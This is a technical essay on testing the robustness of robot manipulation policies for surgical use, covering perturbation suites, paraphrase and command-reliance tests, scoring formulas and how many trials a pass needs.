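Guo and colleagues give the Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 0.3, which looks doubtful and is several times larger than the uniform noise. In a separate experiment, they gradually increased the action noise. The success rate of π0 fell to 52.4% at a noise level of 0.05, which is 2.5% of the allowed range, and to zero at 0.1. A robot that always fails at 0.1 is unlikely to succeed in 31.4% of trials at 0.3. The printed value may be an error, or the two experiments may have applied the noise differently.

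The average success rates support the finding by Guo and colleagues that perturbing actions does the most damage: 44.5% for action, 62.6% for observation, 74.8% for the environment and 80.9% for instructions. But the comparison depends on how strong each perturbation was. The gradual experiment measured every noise level as a percentage of the largest allowed value. A 5% change in a pixel may be barely visible, while a 5% error at every step can make an arm drift away from its target.

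The averages also hide some exceptions. Turning one pixel in ten fully black or white reduced success to 20.8%, the lowest rate of all 17 perturbations. A sudden push on the arm reduced it to 37.1%. Guo and colleagues count the push as environmental because the force comes from outside. If they had counted it as an action perturbation, the environmental average would have risen to about 94%.

Some of these tests are hard to repeat on physical equipment. When the team moved to a real arm, they disturbed its motor calibration and interfered with its communication cable, but left out the pushes because these could have damaged the robot.

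### Why small errors build up

A short calculation shows where the square comes from in the theoretical result that Guo and colleagues cite about errors in a closed loop.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as the scene looks like its training data. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step also goes wrong. A mistake at the first of $T$ steps spoils all $T$ of them, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most about

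$$\varepsilon T+\varepsilon(T-1)+\dots+\varepsilon\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

If the policy has learned to recover within $k$ steps, each mistake spoils only $k$ of them, and the limit is $\varepsilon kT$.

A robot that makes 15 movements a second for 20 seconds takes 300 steps. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the limit is 45 bad steps without recovery, or 3 if it recovers in ten steps. Doubling the length of the task raises these limits to 180 and 6.

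These are upper limits, and a policy that gets camera feedback on its errors will often do better. Still, the pattern fits what Guo and colleagues observed. Action perturbations did more damage on a set of longer tasks. On the real arm, models without special training swung widely around their targets and sometimes knocked over the bowl they were meant to grasp.

In simulation, the policy in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (Lin, Li and Au, 2025) grasped an object in 53.8% of trials when allowed one attempt and 58.0% when allowed two. If the second attempt had been as good as the first and independent of it, the rate would have been about 79%. A failed attempt therefore seems to leave the robot with poor chances, although some starting positions may have been too hard and the time limit was the same for two attempts as for one.

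### What a noise level means in millimetres

A noise level of 0.05 has physical meaning only if we know how far the robot moves in response to a command of 1. For the needle robot, we assume that this distance is 2 mm per step, and that the robot carries out 30 steps, or two seconds of movement, before it uses a new image. The policy that Han and colleagues trained plans this far ahead.

Random errors partly cancel out. If each error is equally likely to take any value up to $a$ in either direction, its typical size is $a/\sqrt3$, and the total after $n$ steps is typically $a\sqrt{n/3}$. A constant error of $b$ does not cancel, so it adds up to $nb$ after $n$ steps.

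| Disturbance | Error in one step | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.05 | Up to 0.1 mm | About 0.3 mm |
| Random noise of 0.1 | Up to 0.2 mm | About 0.6 mm |
| Constant bias of 0.03 | 0.06 mm | 1.8 mm |

Surgical needles are about 1 mm wide, according to Lin and colleagues. In this example, the random noise leaves the gripper within a needle's width of its target, but the bias moves it almost two widths away, even though the bias adds a smaller error at each step. This would explain why a bias of 0.03 did more harm to π0 than uniform noise of up to 0.04. The final errors are proportional to the assumed step size, so they would double for a robot with 4 mm steps.

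Errors of this size matter more for a needle than for a bowl, which a simulated arm can grasp even if it is slightly off target. But a surgical robot could take smaller steps and look at the scene more often.

### Does protection against image noise help elsewhere?

Hardening a model against poor images may not help it cope with other disturbances. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, which finds distracting parts of the camera image and paints over them before the image reaches the policy. Adding BYOVLA to π0 raised the success rate by 7.3 percentage points under image noise and by 22.3 points with faulty pixels, but lowered it when the colours changed or the image shifted. The average gain was 4.0 points over the six image perturbations and zero over the other perturbations.

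This makes sense, because repainting an image does not help with a worn motor. A suite that tested only images would have shown an improvement, even though the robot was no better protected against faults in its arm.

Protection against one kind of disturbance can carry over to another. When Guo and colleagues combined BYOVLA with a different model, OpenVLA, success under two of the three kinds of altered command rose by more than 10 points. They also trained a version of π0 to choose the same movements when its inputs changed, but not on movement errors. Its success rate under a constant movement bias still rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Training that changes the policy itself may therefore help against several kinds of disturbance, but testers have to measure its effect on each kind separately.

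### Five disturbances on a surgical robot

Lin and colleagues provide some of the little evidence from a surgical robot that acts. They trained a grasping policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a da Vinci system with a stereo endoscope. On a silicone pad, the robot picked up a 20 mm needle in 70% of 20 undisturbed trials. They then ran 20 trials under each of five disturbances:

| Disturbance | How they produced it | Success rate |
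|---|---|---|
| Background | They wrapped the pad in printed pictures of surgical scenes | 65% |
| Camera position | They added errors to the camera's calibration | 65% |
| Movement | They added random errors to the commands | 60% |
| Image | They added noise, blur and missing patches | 60% |
| Moving target | A motorised platform turned the pad back and forth, shifting the target by up to 2 cm | 55% |

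The moving target gave the lowest success rate, which is plausible for a controller that makes only about one decision a second. Breathing moves tissue in a similar way, so a suite for the needle robot should probably include this disturbance. But the difference between 55% and 70% is only 11 versus 14 successes in 20 trials, which could easily be chance.

The small drops elsewhere are less reassuring than they look, because the errors in camera position, movement and image were of the same kind and size as those Lin and colleagues had used in training. The movement errors were at most 1% of the largest step, a fifth of the level at which π0 failed about half the time. A person could also mark the needle and gripper with a few clicks before a trial, which makes an unfamiliar background much less of a problem.

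The team also tested the robot on a pig's stomach, where it picked up the needle in 65% of undisturbed trials. The rate fell to 55% both when they pushed part of the needle into the tissue and when they partly covered it in blood. Both tests are closer to surgery than noise added by a computer, and neither needed elaborate equipment.

### What random noise leaves out

Many surgical robots move their instruments with cables, which stretch and go slack. Lin and colleagues name slack and *hysteresis*, in which the instrument's position depends on how it got there, as causes of error in surgical robots such as the da Vinci. But their simulator represents these faults with a fresh random error at each step, which behaves quite differently.

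Slack produces *backlash*. When a motor reverses, it first has to take up the loose cable, and the tip of the instrument stays still until it has done so. If the motor's position is $m$ and the slack is $b$, the tip's position is roughly

$$\text{tip}=\begin{cases}m-b/2 & \text{while moving right}\\ m+b/2 & \text{while moving left}\end{cases}$$

With 0.6 mm of slack, for example, the same motor reading can correspond to two tip positions 0.6 mm apart. The error is the same every time the robot approaches from the same side, so it does not average out like random noise. It also appears mainly when the robot changes direction, which it does often while lining up the gripper with a needle. Neither the five action perturbations that Guo and colleagues used nor the delayed and dropped commands in LIBERO-MOR depend on the direction of movement.

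Wear adds another difficulty because it changes over time. Guo and colleagues represent it with a constant bias, which is closer to the real fault than random noise is. But a real cable may loosen over many operations, so a robot that passed with a new instrument might fail with an old one. Neither study compared new and worn instruments, so they do not show how large the effect would be.

Some evidence suggests that simulators with injected noise miss things that matter on real hardware. Lin and colleagues keep the gripper still for the first few steps of each trial while the policy collects images. This pause seemed not to help in simulation, where the policy succeeded in 53.8% of trials with it and 62.0% without it. On the real robot, removing the pause reduced success from 75% to 35%. The researchers did not trace the cause, which could as easily be the camera images as the cables. Still,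 a developer relying on the simulator would have removed a feature that helped on the real robot.

Testers could use the replay method from SegSTRONG-C to measure mechanical faults. They could play the same recorded movements through a new instrument and a heavily used one, film both, and measure how far apart the tips end up. A test suite could then inject realistic errors based on these differences, including how they vary with direction, and use them to set severity levels in millimetres.

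## Does passing a paraphrase test show that a device understands commands?

Passing a paraphrase test does not by itself show that a device understands commands. In this test, testers reword a command without changing its meaning and check whether the device still completes the task. A device that ignores its commands can pass, because rewording them doesn't change what it does. Several general-purpose robot models seem to have done well in simulation partly for this reason. Testers can check whether a device uses its commands by leaving the command blank or asking for something else, and watching what it does.

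### Writing a pool of commands

Testers can replace words with synonyms, restructure the sentence, add irrelevant context, or describe an object instead of naming it. In one example from *LIBERO-Plus*, a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) also imitate the mistakes of speech recognition software.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) includes 80 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has 50 versions of its command, ten of each of five kinds. GPT5.4, a language model, wrote these 4,000 commands, and people reviewed them. The robot models' training data included none of them, but it did include 20 simpler paraphrases for each task.

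The first five rows below use the kinds of change from RoboPRO, with an invented example of each for the needle robot.

| Kind of change | Version of "pick up the needle" |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "We're running ten minutes late, so pick up the needle." |
| Mention of other objects | "Leave the gauze and the scissors, and pick up the needle." |
| Indirect reference | "Pick up the curved thing we sew with." |
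| Reasoning | "I'm about to close this cut, so you'll want the needle in your gripper." |
| Polite or colloquial | "Could you, um, get me the needle?" |
| Synonym | "Grasp the needle and lift it." |
| Sentence structure | "The needle needs picking up." |
| Transcription error | "Pick up the noodle." |

Transcription errors differ from the rest because the surgeon's own words were clear. A robot can reasonably treat "noodle" as "needle". But if the software transcribes "left" as "right", the policy receives a valid command for the wrong movement, and nothing in the text reveals the error. Testers would have to play recorded speech to the whole product to catch such an error.

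Xie and colleagues set severity levels for inserted text by dividing the amount of noise by the length of the original command. This works for gibberish but not for changes of meaning. Changing "left" to "right" alters one word and sends the gripper to the wrong needle, whereas a polite preamble may add ten words without changing the meaning.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Two of the needle commands may be ambiguous. "Could you get me the needle?" might mean that the surgeon wants the robot to hand it over. "The curved thing we sew with" is clear only if there is one needle on the pad. If no one checks these commands before they go into a suite, the suite might fail a robot for a sensible response.

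Language models can help check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but not reliably. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, asked one model to write paraphrases that preserved every object, position and goal, and a second model to judge whether the meaning was the same. They also converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discarded paraphrases whose numbers were too far from the original's. One of the researchers then read the 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 78, about a third, changed the task.

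Their main results held up when they counted only the paraphrases this person had approved. But an error rate of a third would be far too high for a pass-or-fail test of a medical device. One reader's opinion is also weak evidence, especially since this reader knew the study's hypotheses. A surgical test suite could follow the Chinese retinal test set, for which several specialists graded each photograph independently.

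### A small loss that looked like robustness

LIBERO-Plus alters seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the command, lighting, background and image noise. The researchers generated 14,000 test cases and removed those that all or most of their models solved. This left 10,030, of which 1,537 change the command.

Across ten models, rewording the commands lowered the success rate by an average of 25.3 percentage points. Only background changes lowered it less, by about 23 points, while a new camera viewpoint lowered it by about 62. Guo and colleagues likewise found that disturbances to the instructions did the least damage of the four places where they introduced them.

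One model, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 15.6 points. The LIBERO-Plus researchers considered whether it was good at language, was picking out keywords, or was hardly using the command. They thought the keyword explanation was unlikely because the model also coped when they replaced the keywords with descriptions. To test the other two explanations, they gave it no command. Its success on one group of grocery-picking tasks barely changed.

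Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *When Vision Overrides Language* and published the figures. The table combines their results for OpenVLA-OFT with that model's scores on the reworded commands in LIBERO-Plus.

| Group of tasks | Original command | Reworded command | No command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (which item to pick up) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Spatial (which position to pick from) | 97.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
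| Long (several steps) | 94.5% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Goal (different tasks in one scene) | 97.9% | 53.2% | 10.0% |

The comparison is approximate because LIBERO-Plus had removed many of its easier cases. Still, in three of the four groups the model did about as well with no command as with a reworded one. Its 99.0% score on reworded Object commands is therefore not evidence that it understood them.

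The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera which one to do. In the other groups, the scene often reveals the task. LIBERO-Plus reports a marked loss without commands only on the Long tasks, which conflicts with the figures from Fang and colleagues. The low Goal score is easier to explain, since a robot with no command has to guess among ten tasks.

The suite itself can also be tested, by running it on a model trained without commands. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy trained this way succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with commands. A suite cannot measure whether a device understands commands if a policy trained without them does almost as well as one trained with them.

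### Asking for something else

A robot may fail on a blank command simply because it never saw one in training. Giving it a sensible command for a different task avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks, each possible in a scene the models had been trained on. They recorded how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the one it had learned for that scene.

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task instead |
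|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A lack of skill could explain the models' low success on the new tasks, but not why they so often completed the old ones. LIBERO-Plus reports similar cases. When told to put the butter in the basket, a robot put the alphabet soup there, as it had in training.

Testing π0 with a blank command was not enough to show whether it understood commands. Without a command, its average success rate on the original tasks fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, which suggests that it depended heavily on language. But when the command named a different task, it still often did the original one.

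The new commands had some effect on the models. In one set of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up, and average success on the new tasks doubled from 20% to 40%. The familiar object seems to have drawn the robot away from the one in the command.

Li, Tan and colleagues use another task's command to estimate how much of a robot's success depends on the command. One way to write this is

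$$\text{reliance}=\frac{s_{\text{right}}-s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}}}$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the success rate with the right command, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often the robot completes the original task after being told to do another. Suppose two needle robots have the same scores on a paraphrase test, but respond differently to "pick up the gauze":

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
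| Picks up the needle when told to | 90% | 90% |
| Picks it up when the command is reworded | 85% | 85% |
| Picks it up when told to pick up the gauze | 84% | 4% |
| Reliance on the command | 7% | 96% |

Robot A would pass the paraphrase test but still pick up a needle when the surgeon wanted gauze. Rewording the command lowers each robot's score by 5 points. Robot A therefore loses nearly all of the 6 points that depend on the command, while Robot B loses 5 of 86.

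High reliance doesn't prove understanding either, because Robot B might freeze whenever it hears "gauze". Testers also need to count how often it picks up the gauze. In experiments by Li, Tan and colleagues, the original OpenVLA model relied on the command for nearly all of its success, but it depended mostly on the exact words it had learned. A single paraphrase cut its success on the Spatial tasks from 85.6% to 47.6%.

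Testers of the needle robot could borrow a design from *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). It has ten tasks with ten fixed starting scenes each. The robot is tested in every scene with the original command, a paraphrase and the command for another task. A surgical version would need a needle, gauze and perhaps a clip on the pad, and a robot able to pick up all of them. If the robot can only pick up needles, the command only tells it to start, as a button would.

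### When the scene does not give the task away

Li, Tan and colleagues tested three models on the four groups of LIBERO tasks and found that rewording commands reduced performance only where success depended on the command. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost performance only on the Goal tasks. This helps to explain why researchers have reached different conclusions about language, since rewording will look harmless in a suite made up mostly of scenes that reveal the task without the command.

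RoboPRO supports this explanation. Its robot learns 20 tasks in each of four environments, often with irrelevant objects in the way, so it needs the command more. Rewording it lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 65% to 58%, of π0 from 50% to 44%, and of a third model, X-VLA, from 41% to 33%. Changes to objects made almost no difference, and changes to the camera image slightly raised success. But the image changes were mild, so language may not be the greater weakness under harsher conditions.

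Rewording the commands also raised the share of trials with a collision by 5 percentage points for both π0 and π0.5. Li, Eret and colleagues counted a collision when the robot moved an object that wasn't part of the task by more than 1 cm or pushed hard against the furniture. A test suite for surgical robots should record such contact as well as failed tasks, because a robot that misunderstands a command may touch tissue it should have left alone.

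Even on the same tasks, the loss depends heavily on who wrote the paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 10 points on the Goal tasks with the paraphrases by Li, Tan and colleagues. It lost about 33 with those in LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 test items, and the table above implies a loss of about 45 in LIBERO-Plus. Li, Tan and colleagues kept every reference to an object, while the LIBERO-Para researchers attribute most of the loss in their test to new words for objects. A manufacturer could therefore make its test much easier by keeping the word "needle" in every command.

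Good results with altered images don't show that a model can handle reworded commands. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), some of whose results are provisional, reports success rates from 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para, which tests reworded commands. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which includes altered images, ranked only fourth on LIBERO-Para.

Developers can train a model so that rewording a command lowers its success less. Li, Tan and colleagues gave the original OpenVLA about an hour of extra training on the same demonstrations with paraphrased commands, after which a paraphrase no longer lowered its success. The same amount of training with the original commands barely helped. A model could also become immune to rewording by learning to ignore commands, so they repeated the test in which the model is given another task's command. OpenVLA still relied on language as much as before.

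Models that answer questions in text can also be sensitive to wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 language models did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, a general test of knowledge, although the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A medical chatbot would also need to be tested on whether its answers change when the relevant facts do. Its answer to a question about a child's dose should usually change if the tester changes the child's weight, but not if the tester only rewords the question.

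### Absent objects and reversed directions

Another control is to name something that isn't there. If a surgeon asks for a clip and there is no clip on the pad, the robot should not pick up the needle instead.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) studied what happens inside two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, when the command changes. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks and altered the command in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that appear in none of the scenes, and removing the command entirely.

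For each change, they ran the model with the correct command and with the altered one. They then replaced some of the altered run's internal values with those from the correct run, one layer at a time, and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. A large effect means the layer carries information from the command that influences the movement. Because this method is slow, they used a faster approximation for most of the analysis and checked it on selected layers.

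Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing commands, but only slightly to commands that used more general words or named absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. A robot like this may carry on as usual when the surgeon asks for something that isn't there.

The findings for π0.5 are less certain because the approximation barely correlated with the direct measurements (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs.

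Wulff and Cangelosi did not use either model to control a robot in this study. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly went right when told "right" would show a larger error if the demonstration had gone left. They acknowledge that their results show whether language influences movement, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

Testers can also run these controls on a complete device without seeing its internal values. In *Colosseum V2*, for example, a policy called ACT did almost equally well with the correct command, another task's command, random words or no command.

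### When the robot should not carry out the command

The correct response to every command in a paraphrase test is to do the original task, so the test leaves out commands that call for a question or a refusal. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their alterations do not capture ambiguity. In RoboPRO, even commands that mention several objects identify a single target.

Suppose there are two needles on the pad and the surgeon says "pick up the needle". The robot should ask which one, unless something else makes it clear, such as the surgeon having just pointed to one. To test this, a suite could pair each ambiguous scene with a nearly identical clear one. Testers would count a question as correct in the ambiguous scene and as an error in the clear one. Without the clear scenes, a robot could get full marks by asking about everything, even though constant questions would frustrate the surgeon during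 an operation.

Wrong and unsafe commands are harder to score. If the surgeon asks for an instrument that isn't there, the robot should report that it is missing and stay still. The right response is less clear if the needle is halfway through a blood vessel and the surgeon tells the robot to pull it sideways. Refusing might prevent an injury, or it might delay a surgeon who has seen bleeding that the camera has missed. Clinicians would have to agree on the right responses before testing, and the test may have to leave out cases on which they can't agree.

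Some unsafe commands may not come from the surgeon. The list by Xie and colleagues includes text inserted before or after the real command and text that impersonates someone else. The robot should ignore these additions, so a paraphrase test that rewards completing the original task works here. But the test can't distinguish a robot that recognised the intrusion from one that never processes more than the first few words.

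A surgeon may correct a command while the robot is carrying it out, saying "pick up the needle" and then, as the gripper closes in, "no, the other one". A test that keeps the same command for the whole trial can't measure how the robot responds to a correction. Testers would need to give corrections at set points, such as before the grasp, during it and while lifting, and record how long the robot takes to change course and how far it moves in the meantime.

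If the needle robot finished each 30-step plan before accepting a new command, and moved up to 2 mm per step, it could travel as far as 60 mm after the surgeon said "stop". A separate stop control would reduce the danger, but the suite would have to test that control too.

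## How is a suite scored, and how many trials does a pass need?

Most suites report a device's success rate under perturbation and compare it with its rate without perturbation. That comparison can favour a weak device, and an overall score depends on how testers weight the perturbations. The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures have to be. At 95% confidence, a device needs 299 trials without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time, and 2,995 to show less than 0.1%. The pass mark should be based on an analysis of what a failure would do to a patient.

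### The main scores

Suppose the needle robot succeeds in 90% of clean trials, and in 85%, 70% and 40% of trials under mild, medium and strong blur. The clean success rate is $s_0$, and the rates at the $L$ severity levels are $s_1,\dots,s_L$.

| Score | Formula | Needle robot |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute performance, averaged over severities | $\bar{s}=(s_1+\dots+s_L)/L$ | 65% |
| Drop | $s_0-\bar{s}$ | 25 percentage points |
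| Retention ratio | $\bar{s}/s_0$ | 72% |
| Worst case | $\min(s_1,\dots,s_L)$ | 40% |

A score averaged over severity levels can hide failure at the most severe ones. In Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-MOR results, the model TBD-VLA averaged 39% success with ambiguous commands and 36% with missing position readings. Its success rate stayed between 38% and 40% at every level of command ambiguity, but with missing readings it fell from 68% at the mildest level to 0.5% at the strongest.

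The worst-case score has a different problem, because the lowest of many measured rates is partly due to bad luck. If a robot truly succeeds 90% of the time in each of 66 conditions and testers run 20 trials per condition, there is about a 53% chance that at least one condition will show a success rate of 70% or less. Testers should repeat the worst condition with fresh trials before they trust the figure.

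A device that chooses between a few answers needs a further correction, because it will sometimes be right by guessing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of language models, subtracts the accuracy expected by chance, $c$, from both rates:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Suppose an AI model sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal, with equal numbers of each, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when testers add noise. Its ordinary retention ratio is 78% (70/90). But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model's advantage over guessing has halved, from 40 percentage points to 20.

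ImageNet-C, the suite of altered photographs, divides a model's errors under each corruption by those of an older model, AlexNet, under the same corruption (*Reliable Virtual Sensing*, 2026). This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it makes the score depend on which corruptions AlexNet handled badly.

### How retention can flatter a weak device

During open surgery, an assistant often holds the loose thread out of the way while the surgeon stitches. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four policies to find and grasp a thread trailing from a silicone pad. They ran 20 trials of each policy over the blue surgical drape used in training. They also tested the policies without the drape, which left the table, instruments and clutter in the cameras' view.

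| Policy | With drape | Without drape | Drop (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 55 | 15% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 25 | 62% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 67% |

ACT and Diffusion Policy did equally badly without the drape, but ACT has the higher retention ratio because it did worse with the drape. The drop in performance has a similar weakness, since it is the same for SmolVLA and π0 although π0 did better under both conditions.

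*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a similar case with medical images. Under common corruptions, ABMIL retained 96% of its clean performance and ZACH-ViT retained 92%. But ABMIL had a lower clean score on most of the datasets, and ZACH-ViT ranked first on both clean and corrupted images.

Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the clean and perturbed rates alongside the retention ratio. The perturbed rate is the most useful for a pass-or-fail decision, because patients are affected by how often the robot actually fails, whatever its clean rate. The retention ratio is more useful to developers who want to know how much a perturbation reduces performance.

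The type of failure matters too. Without the drape, ACT usually reached for the thread but got the depth wrong. Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of trials, which includes trials where the arm drifted to an unrelated part of the workspace. The table counts both as failures, but a surgeon might find it much harder to work beside an arm that wanders than one that stops a centimetre short.

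### Counting tests or counting domains

Two hypothetical devices are each tested with ten vision perturbations and three action perturbations. Device A performs very well with poor images but badly with faulty movements, while device B performs fairly well with both.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Average retention ratio, 10 vision tests | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average retention ratio, 3 action tests | 0.40 | 0.75 |
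| Overall, counting every test equally | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Overall, counting the two domains equally | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Device A scores higher if every test counts equally, with an average of $(10\times0.95+3\times0.40)/13=0.82$, but Device B scores higher if the two domains count equally. The ranking changes when vision has 70% of the weight, and ten vision tests out of 13 give it 77%. With equal weight per test, the suite's designers therefore determined the ranking when they chose how many tests to write for each domain, perhaps without noticing.

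The published results for LIBERO-MOR show the same effect. Weighting the 22 perturbation types equally gives UniVLA the lowest retention ratio of the seven models, at 50.2%. Weighting the five domains equally raises it to 56.0%, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT (54.3%) and AVA-VLA (53.0%), because UniVLA is unusually weak at vision, the domain with the most perturbation types. UniVLA's success rate under perturbation is the lowest of the seven with either weighting, which is another reason not to rank devices by retention alone.

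Neither weighting is correct in general, but a hospital can apply its own if the manufacturer publishes the separate results.

### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose the needle robot succeeds in all five of its trials. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^5$. A robot with a true rate of about 55% would have a 5% chance of five straight successes, so the result supports only the claim that the true rate is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. In general, $n$ successes in $n$ trials give a lower bound of

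$$p_L=0.05^{1/n}$$

Turning this around gives the number of trials needed to show that the failure rate is below some limit $f$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The criterion also has to state the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to learned policies, gives about 45 trials for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

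When some trials fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation, to find a lower bound on the true success rate. The policy that Han and colleagues trained to pick up needles succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of about 80%. π0 succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on the thread, which gives a lower bound of only about 54%. The pass rule should therefore compare the lower bound with the required rate. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass a 95% requirement with 19 successes in 20 trials, for which the lower bound is only 78%.

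A rule that allows no failures can also fail good devices. The table below shows three tests that a device with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, and how often a device with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass each one.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a device with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

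With the shortest test, one good device in four fails by chance. The manufacturer may then be tempted to rerun the test and submit the better result, which would invalidate the 95% confidence level. *CORE-RL* suggests testing in stages and continuing only while a pass still looks feasible. This can avoid many trials on a device that is unlikely to pass, but testers have to set the stopping rule in advance and account for checking the results repeatedly.

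These numbers apply to each condition separately. LIBERO-MOR has 66 combinations of perturbation and severity, with 200 trials of each per model, so even a perfect score on one combination would only rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%. Ruling out 1% in all 66 would take 19,734 trials, or about 27 days of continuous testing on a physical robot at two minutes per trial. Pooling the conditions would take far fewer trials, but would give only the average failure rate across them.

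### Telling two devices apart

Comparing devices can take even more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. Robotics researchers seldom run that many. In one of the more careful protocols, described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation.

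*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked claims of a new best result on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks behind many of the suites discussed so far. Only 19.8% of the improvements could be shown to be statistically significant from the published scores. The others may be real, but an average success rate doesn't give enough information to tell.

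Average success rates don't show how often two policies disagree on the same trial. Suppose two policies each attempt the same 500 trials, and B succeeds in five more than A. If they disagreed on only five trials and B succeeded in all five, the chance of a result at least that lopsided between equally good policies would be about 3%. If they disagreed on 25 trials and B succeeded in 15 of them, the chance would be about 21%. The averages are the same in both cases, so a suite for medical devices should publish the result of every trial.

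### What the trial counts assume

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent random samples of the conditions of use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states this assumption formally, defining each test environment as an independent draw from the distribution of real environments in which the robot is supposed to work.

A test suite violates the second half of this assumption because testers choose the perturbations. If the needle robot succeeds in all 299 trials with 10% of its view hidden by smoke, the result rules out a 1% failure rate for pickups on that pad in that much smoke. Estimating the failure rate for next month's operations also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in them.

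Trials on a physical robot are hard to make independent. *Physical AI* warns that they may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous running. A badly calibrated camera, for example, could spoil every trial in a morning. Suppose testers run 300 trials in 30 sessions of ten, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2. A standard adjustment divides the number of trials by $1+(10-1)\times0.2=2.8$, leaving the equivalent of about 107 independent trials. With no failures, the testers could rule out failure rates above about 2.8%, instead of above 1%.

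It may be better to count objects than trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects. If a manufacturer wants to claim that its robot can handle any needle, three hundred trials with three types of needle are a sample of three.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried π0 with a surgeon who was stitching a practice pad. The robot followed the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%. But the stitches came in five rounds of five, and the robot completed only three rounds, or 60%. Both failures came on the fifth stitch, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the task gets harder along the wound. The 92% is higher than the 75% from the controlled trials partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as they might for a human assistant. Percentages like these can't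 be interpreted unless the suite defines what counts as a trial and how much help is allowed.

### What a success can hide

A success rate doesn't show how a robot completed the task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, October 2026) looked only at successful trials of simulated robot arms and measured how the movements changed under the perturbations in LIBERO-Plus. One trial counted as a success even though the robot dropped a bowl and had to pick it up again before putting it on the plate.

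Two models had nearly the same success rate on one group of tasks when the camera moved, but their successful trials were very different. The table gives the typical change from clean trials.

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the camera moved | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Time taken | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Opening and closing of the gripper | +37.8% | +2.5% |
| Jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means abrupt movement. Across 63 combinations of model, task group and perturbation, success tended to fall more when behaviour changed more, but the correlations were only moderate (0.56 at most), so testers can't infer one from the other.

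Higham and colleagues acknowledge that studying only successes can hide a decline in performance. If a perturbation turns every clumsy recovery into a failure, the remaining successes will look smoother than before, even though the robot has become worse. Behaviour scores should therefore be reported with the success rate.

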